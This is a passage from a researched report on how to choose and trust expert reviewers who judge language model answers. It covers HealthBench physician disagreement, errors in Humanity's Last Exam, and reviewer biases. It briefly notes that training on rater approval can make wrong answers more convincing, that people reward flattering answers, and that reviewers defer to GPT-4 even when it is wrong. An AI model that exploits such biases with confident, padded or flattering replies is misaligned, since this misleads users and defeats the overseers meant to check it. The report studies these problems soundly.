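If B judges independently, the second ratio is also 4. The combined ratio is then 16, and the probability rises to 16/17, or about 94%. If B copies A, the second ratio is 1/1 and the probability stays at 80%. The same is true if B agrees with A 60% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong, because 0.6/0.6 is also 1. A platform can prevent direct copying by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer. It can't remove the dependence that comes from having studied the same textbooks, and Goldman thinks such shared influences are widespread within a field.

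Goldman's third kind of evidence is experts' ratings of other experts, including credentials. He treats these ratings as another form of agreement. A medical school, for example, certifies a student when she has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that her examiners consider fundamental. The certificate is good evidence only if the examiners are right, because otherwise it shows that she has learned their mistake.

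The fourth is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Laypeople can often find out who paid for a study, so this evidence is fairly easy to use. It doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias. For instance, a profession competing for funding may exaggerate the strength of its findings, and asking more of its members would then only produce more agreement.

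Goldman thinks the best evidence of expertise may be a track record. Even if only experts can assess a claim today, anyone may be able to check it later. Few people can predict the date of an eclipse, but on the day everyone in the right place can see whether it happens. A patient who knows nothing about lungs can likewise tell whether he breathes better after treatment. Experts with proven records can also train others or vouch for them, which provides evidence about people whose own records no one has checked. But track records are usually unavailable, and a juror, for example, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

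A platform is better placed than a juror to judge expertise, because it can keep every verdict a reviewer gives. But those verdicts show how reliable the reviewer is only once someone learns whether they were correct. If the platform checks them by asking more physicians, it is again relying on how many physicians agree.

### When experience leads to good judgement

Psychologists have studied which kinds of work produce good track records. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were impressively good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for developing such expertise. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear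 feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, though at first they couldn't explain to researchers how they knew. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already be reflected in that price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

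A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to their expertise, because a false intuition feels the same as a sound one. Reliability also varies by task within a profession. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that listed occupations with good and poor expert performance and put physicians, nurses and auditors on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A credential check will miss it, because the auditor has the same qualification for both tasks.

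The best-known test of experts in an irregular environment comes from politics. Philip Tetlock asked about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts to make some 28,000 predictions, then checked them against what happened. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay Tetlock wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. The better forecasters differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. They drew on many sources and often said "maybe", while the worse forecasters applied one big idea to everything and were more confident.

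Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the experts clearly beat a comparison group of undergraduates, which suggests that knowledge has some value, although years of experience and working in their own specialism made no difference. The economist John Cochrane defended the forecasters who rely on one big idea. He argued that they are good at understanding causes and making conditional forecasts, such as what a tax cut would do if nothing else changed, and that Tetlock's exercises didn't measure this. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011). Language models' answers often include conditional claims, so Cochrane's objection matters for reviewers too.

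The first study also gave its anonymous participants little reason to try hard. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports on a later competition with public winners, sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The competition scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance would score 0.04 if it happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Each year, Tetlock's team moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite groups. These forecasters kept their lead the following year, although some experts the team consulted had expected their luck to run out. The average of their second-year forecasts beat the sponsor's target for the fourth year.

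This is good evidence for selecting people by their past accuracy. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may have come from people working in elite teams or being told they were exceptional. The method also depends on having questions whose answers eventually become known, and many review tasks don't have them.

### Two review tasks compared

The lung specialist can see on an X-ray whether a lung has collapsed and whether it has expanded again after treatment. She has probably seen many cases and learned within days how most of them turned out, so both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold. A platform that confirms her identity and specialty and tests her on sample answers has good reason to trust her verdict on the surgery. She has learned less about how a frightened patient will read two paragraphs of advice, because she rarely finds out what a stranger did after reading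 them. Her verdict on that point may be no better than a nurse's or a careful layperson's.

Suppose a political scientist reviews a model's answer about whether a military government will still be in power in five years. She can check that the answer names the right general and describes the last coup correctly. But she may never have had useful feedback on five-year forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political prediction as close to impossible for anyone. If she fails the answer because she expects the government to fall sooner, her doctorate makes that verdict hardly any more reliable. The platform would do better to ask her to check the facts and whether the forecast is presented as uncertain, and to leave the forecast itself to people with good forecasting records.

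Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical of experts in general, citing evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. The contrast between the neonatal nurses and the political forecasters suggests that his view is too broad. It describes the first task poorly, though it is a fair warning about the second.

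### What happened to encyclopaedias run by experts

Online encyclopaedias had to decide whom to admit as experts years before language model platforms did. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched Nupedia in March 2000 as a free encyclopaedia whose editors would, with few exceptions, hold PhDs. An article had to pass seven stages: assignment, finding a lead reviewer, lead review, open review, lead copyediting, open copyediting, and final approval. When Nupedia closed in September 2003, only about two dozen articles had completed the process.

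Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project to supply Nupedia with drafts. It let anyone write, and had close to 20,000 articles after about a year. Many of its early articles were short and rough, so the count somewhat overstates its advantage over Nupedia. Nupedia also lost its paid editor in early 2002, when Wales's company stopped funding Sanger's job. But Nupedia was already slow before then, and its review process was a likely cause. Each article needed several busy people to act in turn, so one who didn't reply could hold up everyone else.

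Sanger tried again with Citizendium, which opened to the public in March 2007. Contributors had to use their real names. Anyone could write, but editors with evidence of expertise guided the articles in their field, settled disputes about content and approved finished versions. This removed part of Nupedia's bottleneck, because readers could see a draft before an expert had approved it. Still, by the mid-2010s editors had approved only about 160 of the site's roughly 17,000 articles, or around 1%, and few people were still contributing. The rules may not be the main reason, since Citizendium was competing for volunteers with a Wikipedia that was already enormous.

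Wikipedia did not check its editors' credentials, and one of its trusted administrators, known as Essjay, falsely described himself as a tenured professor of religion with a doctorate in theology. *The New Yorker* repeated the claim in a profile of Wikipedia in July 2006. In early 2007 he took a job with Wikia, a company Jimmy Wales had co-founded, and revealed that he was Ryan Jordan, aged 24. He had no doctorate and had never taught. The magazine published a correction. Wales first defended Jordan, then asked him to step down, and Jordan left Wikipedia in March.

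A credential check would have exposed the claim quickly, but it would have revealed little about how well he did most of his work, which was administrative. Other editors had watched him do that work for years and had promoted him largely because of it. The claim did harm when he used the title to win arguments. For example, he defended a popular guide to Catholicism as a source by saying that he assigned it to his students. Wales later proposed a voluntary scheme for verifying credentials, but Wikipedia's editors did not adopt it.

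### How strict should admission be?

Nupedia's small output shows one cost of admitting only the best qualified, and the hidden test described above shows how steep that cost can be. Suppose 200 people apply to a platform, half of whom judge 90% of answers correctly and half 70%. The platform gives each of them 20 test items:

| Pass mark | Strong reviewers admitted | Weak reviewers admitted | Total | Average accuracy |
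|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 96 | 24 | 120 | 86% |
| 19 of 20 | 39 | 1 | 40 | about 90% |

The stricter mark raises average accuracy by less than four percentage points and excludes two-thirds of the reviewers, most of them good ones who were unlucky on one or two items. With 40 reviewers instead of 120, the platform might get only one verdict on each answer instead of three. A longer test would separate good reviewers from weak ones while excluding fewer good ones, but busy specialists may not take it. The choice of mark also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A platform that labels answers about drug doses has more reason to accept the smaller pool than one that ranks summaries of history books.

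The table is based on the assumption that the gold labels are right. But suppose some lung specialists treat a small collapsed lung with a drain at once, while others, equally competent, wait to see whether it heals. If the first group writes the test, the second group will fail it. The admitted reviewers will then agree more often, and the operator could easily mistake this for higher quality. Credentials can have the same effect over a longer period if one school of thought controls the training.

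A platform can reduce this risk by building its entry test from cases that later events have settled, or on which the rival schools agree. It can also recruit from each school. Forum AI assembles each panel from people with different professional and political outlooks, so a candidate has to reason well but doesn't have to share the company's conclusions. Even so, Goldfarb and colleagues say it is still unknown whether another panel of equally qualified experts would have set materially different standards. To find out, a platform would have to recruit a second panel and have both judge the same answers separately.

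## How often do experts disagree about the same answer, and why?

OpenAI's HealthBench includes a public record of physicians judging the same model answers. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's reply and one criterion, which physicians mark as met or not met. For the emphysema question, a criterion might be whether the reply tells the patient to see a doctor. The record contains 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. About 94% of the cases have exactly two verdicts, and none has more than five.

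Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The resulting kappa is about 0.36, which is better than chance but well below the agreement a developer would want before treating a single label as "correct".

Physicians also disagree when no language model is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% on atypia, a borderline finding between normal tissue and cancer. In trials of a new psychiatric manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the clinicians had structured criteria. Some of the disagreement in HealthBench therefore probably comes from medicine itself and would remain if people had written the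 replies.

The split rate varied somewhat with what the physicians were judging. It was highest for context seeking (30.0%), meaning whether the model asks for facts it needs. It was 25.8% for emergency referrals and lowest for hedging (19.2%), meaning how much doubt the reply expresses.

Other medical benchmarks often report agreement as a balanced F1 score, which is the average of two fractions. The first is the number of cases both physicians marked "met", divided by the average number each marked "met". The second is the same calculation for "not met". If two physicians each mark 80 of 100 cases "met", and they agree on 70 of those and on 10 "not met" cases, the score is the average of 70/80 and 10/20, or about 0.69. Agreement among HealthBench's physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme.

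Two physicians who marked 911 criteria for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, had an agreement score of 0.756, with a kappa of 0.51. Another pair reached 0.89 in *LiveMedBench* (2026). Agreement within one pair is weak evidence about a whole profession, because two colleagues may think alike. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a group of 90 mostly junior physicians with a group of 45 mostly senior ones. Each group made the same 82,500 decisions about Chinese medical answers, and agreement between the groups was substantial but uneven.

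### What a share of the variance means

Borgohain and Mariathas also asked how much of the variation in verdicts came from the physician and how much from the criterion. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 0.18. Each factor's share is the fraction of this variance that it accounts for. The physician's share would be 100% if half the physicians passed everything and the other half failed everything, and zero if all physicians had the same pass rate on comparable cases.

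| Source of variation | Share of variance | Typical distance from the average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | about 7 percentage points |
| Criterion | 15.8% | about 17 percentage points |
| Everything else | 81.8% | not applicable |

The last column is the square root of each source's variance. It shows that even 2.4% can matter, because one physician might pass 84% of cases where another passes 70%. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls this level noise, meaning that some reviewers are consistently stricter than others.

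Still, strict and lenient reviewers caused few of the splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the split rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether physicians passed a reply, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether they disagreed about it, depending on the method. Some criteria are harder to meet, but physicians don't disagree much more about them.

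Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as two kinds of noise. Pattern noise occurs when reviewers differ in which cases they judge strictly. For example, one physician may be strict about drug doses and lenient about tone, while a colleague is the opposite. Occasion noise is a reviewer's inconsistency from one day to the next.

This interpretation overstates the noise. The calculation separates out variance due to the physician and the criterion, but not variance due to the quality of the reply, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies that both physicians recognised. Much of the variance would have been left over even if every pair had agreed perfectly.

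The split rate allows a rough correction. Two matching verdicts have a variance of 0, and a split pair has a variance of 1/2. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or roughly 60% of the total. Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest component, but its share is closer to 60% than 82%. The gap of a little over 20 percentage points reflects differences between replies that physicians agreed on.

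### Firm opinions or changing minds?

The HealthBench data cannot show how much of this disagreement is pattern noise and how much is inconsistency, because either could produce the same disagreement rate. In one hypothetical group of physicians, everyone has firm opinions, and any two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases. In a second group, everyone thinks alike, but 45% of cases are so close that each physician effectively chooses at random between two answers. Two such choices differ half the time, so pairs in this group also disagree on 22.5% of cases.

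A single verdict from each physician can't distinguish the firm physicians from the coin-tossers. Having each physician rate the same cases again would, because the firm physicians would always repeat their verdicts, while the coin-tossers would contradict themselves on 22.5% of cases. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice.

If physicians disagree at random, a platform can average out the randomness by collecting more verdicts. But if they hold firm opinions, more verdicts will only give a better count of how many physicians hold each one, and someone still has to decide what the model should learn.

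How consistently experts rate the same item twice varies widely between studies. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who saw the same atypia slides again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this they suggest that inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench remainder, but they acknowledge that they have no data to confirm it, and atypia is unusually hard to diagnose. The SciArena researchers, by contrast, repeated 94% of their verdicts.

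Lin and colleagues asked some of their experts to score business proposals again after about three months. The second score was the same in 37.5% of cases, one point higher in 37.5%, and one point lower in 25.0%. They don't report the number of repeat scores, which could be as few as eight because the percentages are exact eighths. The result is a reason to collect repeat ratings, but it is a poor estimate of how inconsistent experts are.

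### The effect of missing context

Only a few of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested had much to do with disagreement, and missing context was the most useful. Physicians had separately classified the prompts behind 8,526 of the cases, and it was among these that the split rate was 28.0% with missing or ambiguous information and 13.2% with no uncertainty. Researchers usually express such a difference in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

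odds with missing or ambiguous information = 0.280 / 0.720 = 0.389

odds with no uncertainty = 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.152

The first figure is about 2.55 times the second. In plainer terms, splits were a little over twice as common.

For prompts with only genuine medical uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 1.01 times those for prompts with none. Given the margin of error, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.25, which allows for a modest effect but not one as large as that of missing information. The low rate of disagreement about hedging fits this result, since physicians can agree on whether a reply admits uncertainty.

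These labels explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, even though knowing that a prompt lacks context raises the expected chance of disagreement from 13% to 28%. The labels explain so little because two physicians still usually agree when context is missing, and they sometimes disagree when the prompt is clear.

Missing context can be worth fixing even though it explains little variance. If supplying the missing facts lowered the split rate for those prompts to 13.2%, the number of splits among the 8,526 cases would drop from about 1,640 to about 1,130, or roughly 30%. This is a best case, since prompts that lack context may also be contentious for other reasons. But getting a missing fact from the patient, such as what kind of emphysema he has, costs much less than hiring a third lung specialist.

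Predicting disagreement would help a platform decide which answers need a second reviewer. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to do this from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. They measured the chance that a method would rank a random case that reviewers disagreed on above a random case they agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.58. A more elaborate method, which represented the meaning of the whole text as a list of numbers, scored 0.485. They cite earlier work that scored 0.78 when predicting disagreement about eye scans of people with diabetes, perhaps because difficulty is easier to see in an image than in a conversation.

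Physicians also disagreed more often on borderline replies than on clearly good or bad ones. This finding is partly circular, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured a reply's quality by its pass rate, and two physicians who disagree always produce a pass rate of 50%. When they left a case's own verdicts out of the quality measure, quality explained 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%.

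### What two verdicts can hide

If two physicians disagree about an answer, the profession may be evenly divided, or nine in ten physicians may hold the same view. Other physicians may also disagree with a verdict that two share. Suppose one physician in eight disagrees with the rest on every case. Two physicians chosen at random would disagree on 22% of cases, close to the HealthBench rate, but five would disagree among themselves on 49%. In the coin-tossing example, five physicians would disagree among themselves on 42% of cases.

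In both examples, a platform that asked five physicians would report about twice as much disagreement as one that asked two, even though the physicians were no different. Split rates can therefore be compared only between studies that use the same number of reviewers. A single approval is also weak evidence, because a platform with one reviewer will usually publish an answer that one physician in eight would object to, with no sign of the objection.

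The HealthBench data can't settle whether specialists agree more within their own field either. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that they do, but the published data identify physicians only by number, so the researchers had to guess each one's specialty. They used a language model to assign every prompt to a specialty, then gave each physician the specialty that came up most often in their cases. On average, that specialty appears to have covered only 42% of a physician's cases, so many of the guesses may be wrong, and the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit from matching, for example, lung specialists to lung questions.

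Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. No two specialties differed significantly after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for multiple comparisons. On this evidence, a platform has little reason to give one specialty many more reviewers than another.

### Judging business ideas and research papers

HealthBench uses yes-or-no questions about specific criteria. Experts might disagree more when they score something as broad as originality, and two studies provide some evidence.

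In Lin and colleagues' study, three language technology researchers and six IT industry workers scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. They rated technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need, market size and competitive advantage. Without examples of an expert's scoring, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 34% of the time and another's 2% of the time. Part of this gap may come from differences in the proposals each expert saw, but it suggests that their standards were far apart.

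The researchers also asked the experts to write down their criteria. The researchers first adjusted the model using only a description of each expert's professional background, then repeated the adjustment with the expert's written criteria added. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgement is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have described a standard they hadn't used. The model was small by current standards, and a stronger one might have made better use of the descriptions.

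The model's average accuracy in imitating experts' scores was 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think it did well where the proposal contained the evidence and badly where an expert needed outside knowledge or had to weigh values. This explanation doesn't fit market size, because their paper lists it among the judgements that often need outside knowledge, yet the model matched experts' scores for it 34% of the time. These figures measure how well the model copied individual experts and do not directly show how often the experts agreed with one another.

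*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) used evaluations of working papers in economics and social science from The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research and publishes the results. Most papers had two evaluators, so their ratings can be compared directly. Each evaluator rated a paper from 0 to 100 by its standing among serious research in the same area from the past three years, and gave a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right score.

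In one study of 37 papers, two evaluators' overall ratings of the same paper differed by 11 points on average, and some pairs differed by 30 or 40. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the evaluators put the papers in the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated. With so few papers, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.66. The study mainly tested whether GPT-5 Pro could act as an extra evaluator, and its rankings matched the experts' about as well as the experts' matched each other.

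These evaluators were paid to read whole papers and knew their work would be public, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Some of the gap may not be real disagreement, because the evaluators' own uncertainty ranges often spanned 20 to 40 points. If one evaluator gives a paper 70 and another gives it 81, and both think they could be off by 15 points, their opinions are compatible. A platform that records only the two scores will count this as a disagreement.

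The results for individual criteria are much less certain. The table sets the rank correlations beside Krippendorff's alpha from the study's online *Appendix A*.

| Criterion | Rank correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.13 |
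| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.27 |

Evaluators agreed about claims and evidence nearly as well as they did on the overall rating when measured by rank correlation, but least of all when measured by alpha. The results can differ because alpha accounts for the size of each gap between ratings while rank correlation uses only their order, and because the appendix covers a smaller set of 33 papers. A ranking of criteria that changes this much is a weak basis for deciding which judgements to trust. The overall rating is more consistent, with moderate agreement on both measures.

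### When experts approve a wrong answer

Agreement can also be misleading. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. In the process described in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors first submitted each question to several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees then suggested improvements, and organisers or trained reviewers gave final approval. Every question came with a worked solution.

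In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation that builds AI agents for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used an AI agent to search the literature and had independent experts check the results. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers later ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%. The lower figure may be nearer the truth, because when an answer conflicts with a published paper, the paper may be wrong. Either way, many errors had got past the reviewers.

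One reason is that the reviewers didn't have to check each answer in full. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on a question. A reviewer who spends that time reading the contributor's solution also isn't judging the answer independently. As in Goldman's calculation, her approval adds little evidence that the answer is right if she would probably have approved a wrong one too.

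Ríos blames the rule that questions went to reviewers only if models failed them. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Suppose that 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer. A model that answered one of these correctly would be marked wrong, so nearly all 3,500 would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. This calculation is only illustrative, because some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question, but it shows how filtering for difficulty can turn a low error rate into a high one. A feedback platform that sends experts only the answers on which models and official answers disagree would concentrate errors in the same way.

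The exam had errors in physics as well as in chemistry and biology. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. It also dropped several questions that were inconsistent or too vague to have a single answer.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models tried to solve the question, and staff experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left the other 689 in an "uncertain" group. For each revision, two teams of experts worked separately, and a staff expert then chose one version or combined them.

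The team revised nearly half the questions, but some of the revisions fixed problems such as ambiguous wording and faulty notation rather than wrong answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Many good answers were apparently marked wrong on the original exam.

This evidence also has a weakness, because the checkers consulted models' answers. If several models shared a mistake, an expert might have been more likely to accept it, which would have inflated the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the decision to people, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or official answer. When a confident model contradicts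 the official answer, this may therefore be a useful sign that a person should recheck that answer.

### Sorting the disagreements by cause

Experts can disagree because of a mistake, missing information or different but defensible standards. The same categories apply to wrong answers that experts approved, although no disagreement revealed those errors. The table gives the most likely cause in each case, but several of these judgements are tentative.

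| Case | Likeliest cause | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|
| Extra HealthBench splits on prompts that lack context | Missing information | Splits are about twice as common as on clear prompts |
| Other HealthBench splits | Unknown | No physician judged the same case twice |
| Pathologists who changed their own diagnosis | Mistake or inconsistency | The slide was the same both times |
| Psychiatrists' scores for advice on suicide and self-harm | Different standards | They seem to tolerate different levels of risk |
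| Experts' scores for business proposals | Different standards, with some inconsistency | The experts' scoring styles differed, and some changed their scores later |
| Unjournal ratings | Different standards and an imprecise scale | Evaluators worked carefully but gave wide ranges |
| HLE answers that are plainly wrong | Mistake | Published research or physical law contradicts them |
| HLE questions with ambiguous wording | Missing information | More than one answer fits the question |
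| HLE's 689 "uncertain" questions | Mixed | Some need outside sources or assumptions, and on others experts still disagree |

The second row covers most of the disagreement in the largest dataset, so nobody yet knows which of the three causes is the most common. Knowing the subject of a question doesn't identify the cause either. Two physicians may disagree about the answer to a medical question because one misread a dose, because the patient didn't mention an allergy, or because they accept different risks.

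A platform could learn more about why its reviewers disagree than is possible with HealthBench. It could let reviewers mark a question as "not enough information" and name the missing fact, so that a lung specialist who can't tell which kind of emphysema the patient means doesn't have to guess. It could also show each reviewer a few of the same answers again weeks later, to measure how consistent their judgments are. If two reviewers still disagree after receiving the same facts and checking their own work, the platform would have good reason to record both verdicts and ask each reviewer to explain the standard they used.

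## Which biases do reviewers bring, and what reduces them?

Recording both sides of a disagreement does not help with a mistake that all the reviewers share. Bias shifts verdicts consistently in one direction, as when reviewers overrate confident answers, while noise makes some verdicts too high and others too low.

Suppose a confidently worded answer deserves 5 points out of 10. Ten reviewers each overrate confident answers by one point, and each also strays by about 1.5 points up or down for unrelated reasons. Averaging their scores shrinks the random part, because highs and lows cancel:

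typical random error of the average = 1.5 / √10 ≈ 0.47

With 100 reviewers it falls to 0.15. The extra point for confidence stays, so the average is close to 6 either way.

More reviewers can even make the outcome worse. Suppose a second, cautious answer deserves 5.5, so it is the better of the two. If the random errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a single reviewer will score the confident answer higher about 59% of the time. The average of ten reviewers will favour the confident answer about 77% of the time, and the average of 100 about 99%.

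Whether a reviewer's habit counts as bias or noise depends on how many other reviewers share it. One strict physician among many adds level noise, because lenient colleagues offset her strictness. If a platform recruits only strict physicians, its ratings are biased toward strictness.

### Length, polish and confidence

A reviewer can see at once that an answer is long, well written and confident in tone, but checking its facts takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people use confidence as a substitute for accuracy. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set of answers themselves.

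| Style of answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Because raters can misjudge accuracy in this way, training on their approval can make wrong answers more convincing. The models are now old and the raters were not experts, so the direction of the mistake matters more than the percentages.

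Experts also overrate longer text. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They took ten reviews of submitted papers and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary and copying in the paper's abstract. Then 458 researchers who knew the subject area each judged one review, either original or padded. The padded versions scored about half a point higher on a 7-point scale. The largest effect was on ratings of how well the review covered the required aspects (0.83 points on a 5-point scale), although the padding covered nothing new. Judging a paper review is close to judging a model answer, since both involve grading a page of technical prose.

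In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had polished, mostly because they found them clearer and more exciting. On trustworthiness, some raters clearly favoured the human originals and others strongly favoured the polished versions. This split looks more like pattern noise than a shared bias.

A preference for long or polished answers is a bias only when the length or polish adds nothing. A longer answer about emphysema may be better because it tells the patient when to go to hospital. Developers who correct a reward model for length can therefore remove something useful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two such corrections made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The same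 paper cites evidence that people reward flattering answers, a preference that is harder to justify than one for length.

Comparing raters is one way to tell a bias from a reasonable preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had two people choose the better answer in each of 30 pairs that differed in formatting. Most of the automated judges favored headings and bullet points more than these readers did, but GPT-4o's preference was similar to theirs. The result is only suggestive because there were just two readers, and readers can share a bias too.

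Asking reviewers about errors first may help. One group of Hosking's crowdworkers checked each answer for specific errors before giving it an overall score, while another group gave only the overall score. For almost every type of error, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors crowdworkers had marked than the second group's were. A checklist can make reviewers give more weight to the errors they find, but it doesn't help them notice more errors.

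A reviewer's overall impression of an answer can also affect how she fills in the checklist. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant but also judged them less factual, even though relevance has no bearing on whether a statement is true. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and *JudgmentBench* cites earlier evidence of it in rubric scoring.

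### Deferring to the model

A reviewer who thinks a model knows more than she does may accept its answer when she should be checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants took four steps:

1. They estimated the probability that each answer was right.
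2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always, and revised their estimate.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.
4. They gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After roughly 16 hours of research each, the participants were right on about 74%, no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, reading its answer made them more confident in it, and doing their own research made them more confident still.

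Their explanations show that this happened because many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the model. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." They could still tell good answers from bad to some extent, since their confidence rose less when the model was wrong.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. Experts later looked at the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, and thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

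Deference can also look like successful oversight. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and accepts the model's answer to the rest, where it is right 75% of the time:

accuracy = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85

If she had guessed the rest herself, she would have scored 70%. She therefore beats both the model and her own unaided score without detecting any of the model's errors on questions she couldn't already answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this explains part of an influential 2022 result, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On that study's factual questions, people who got the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. If careful questioning had exposed the model's errors, people who got the right answer might have sent more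 messages, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

Recchia and colleagues caution that the effect may be weaker among experts, for whom checking is easier. A lung specialist knows how to treat a collapsed lung without spending 20 minutes online, but she may be more like the freelancers when an answer involves drug interactions or insurance law. The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models are right more often, so reviewers have better reason to trust them and fewer chances to practise spotting their errors.

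### Anchoring on the draft

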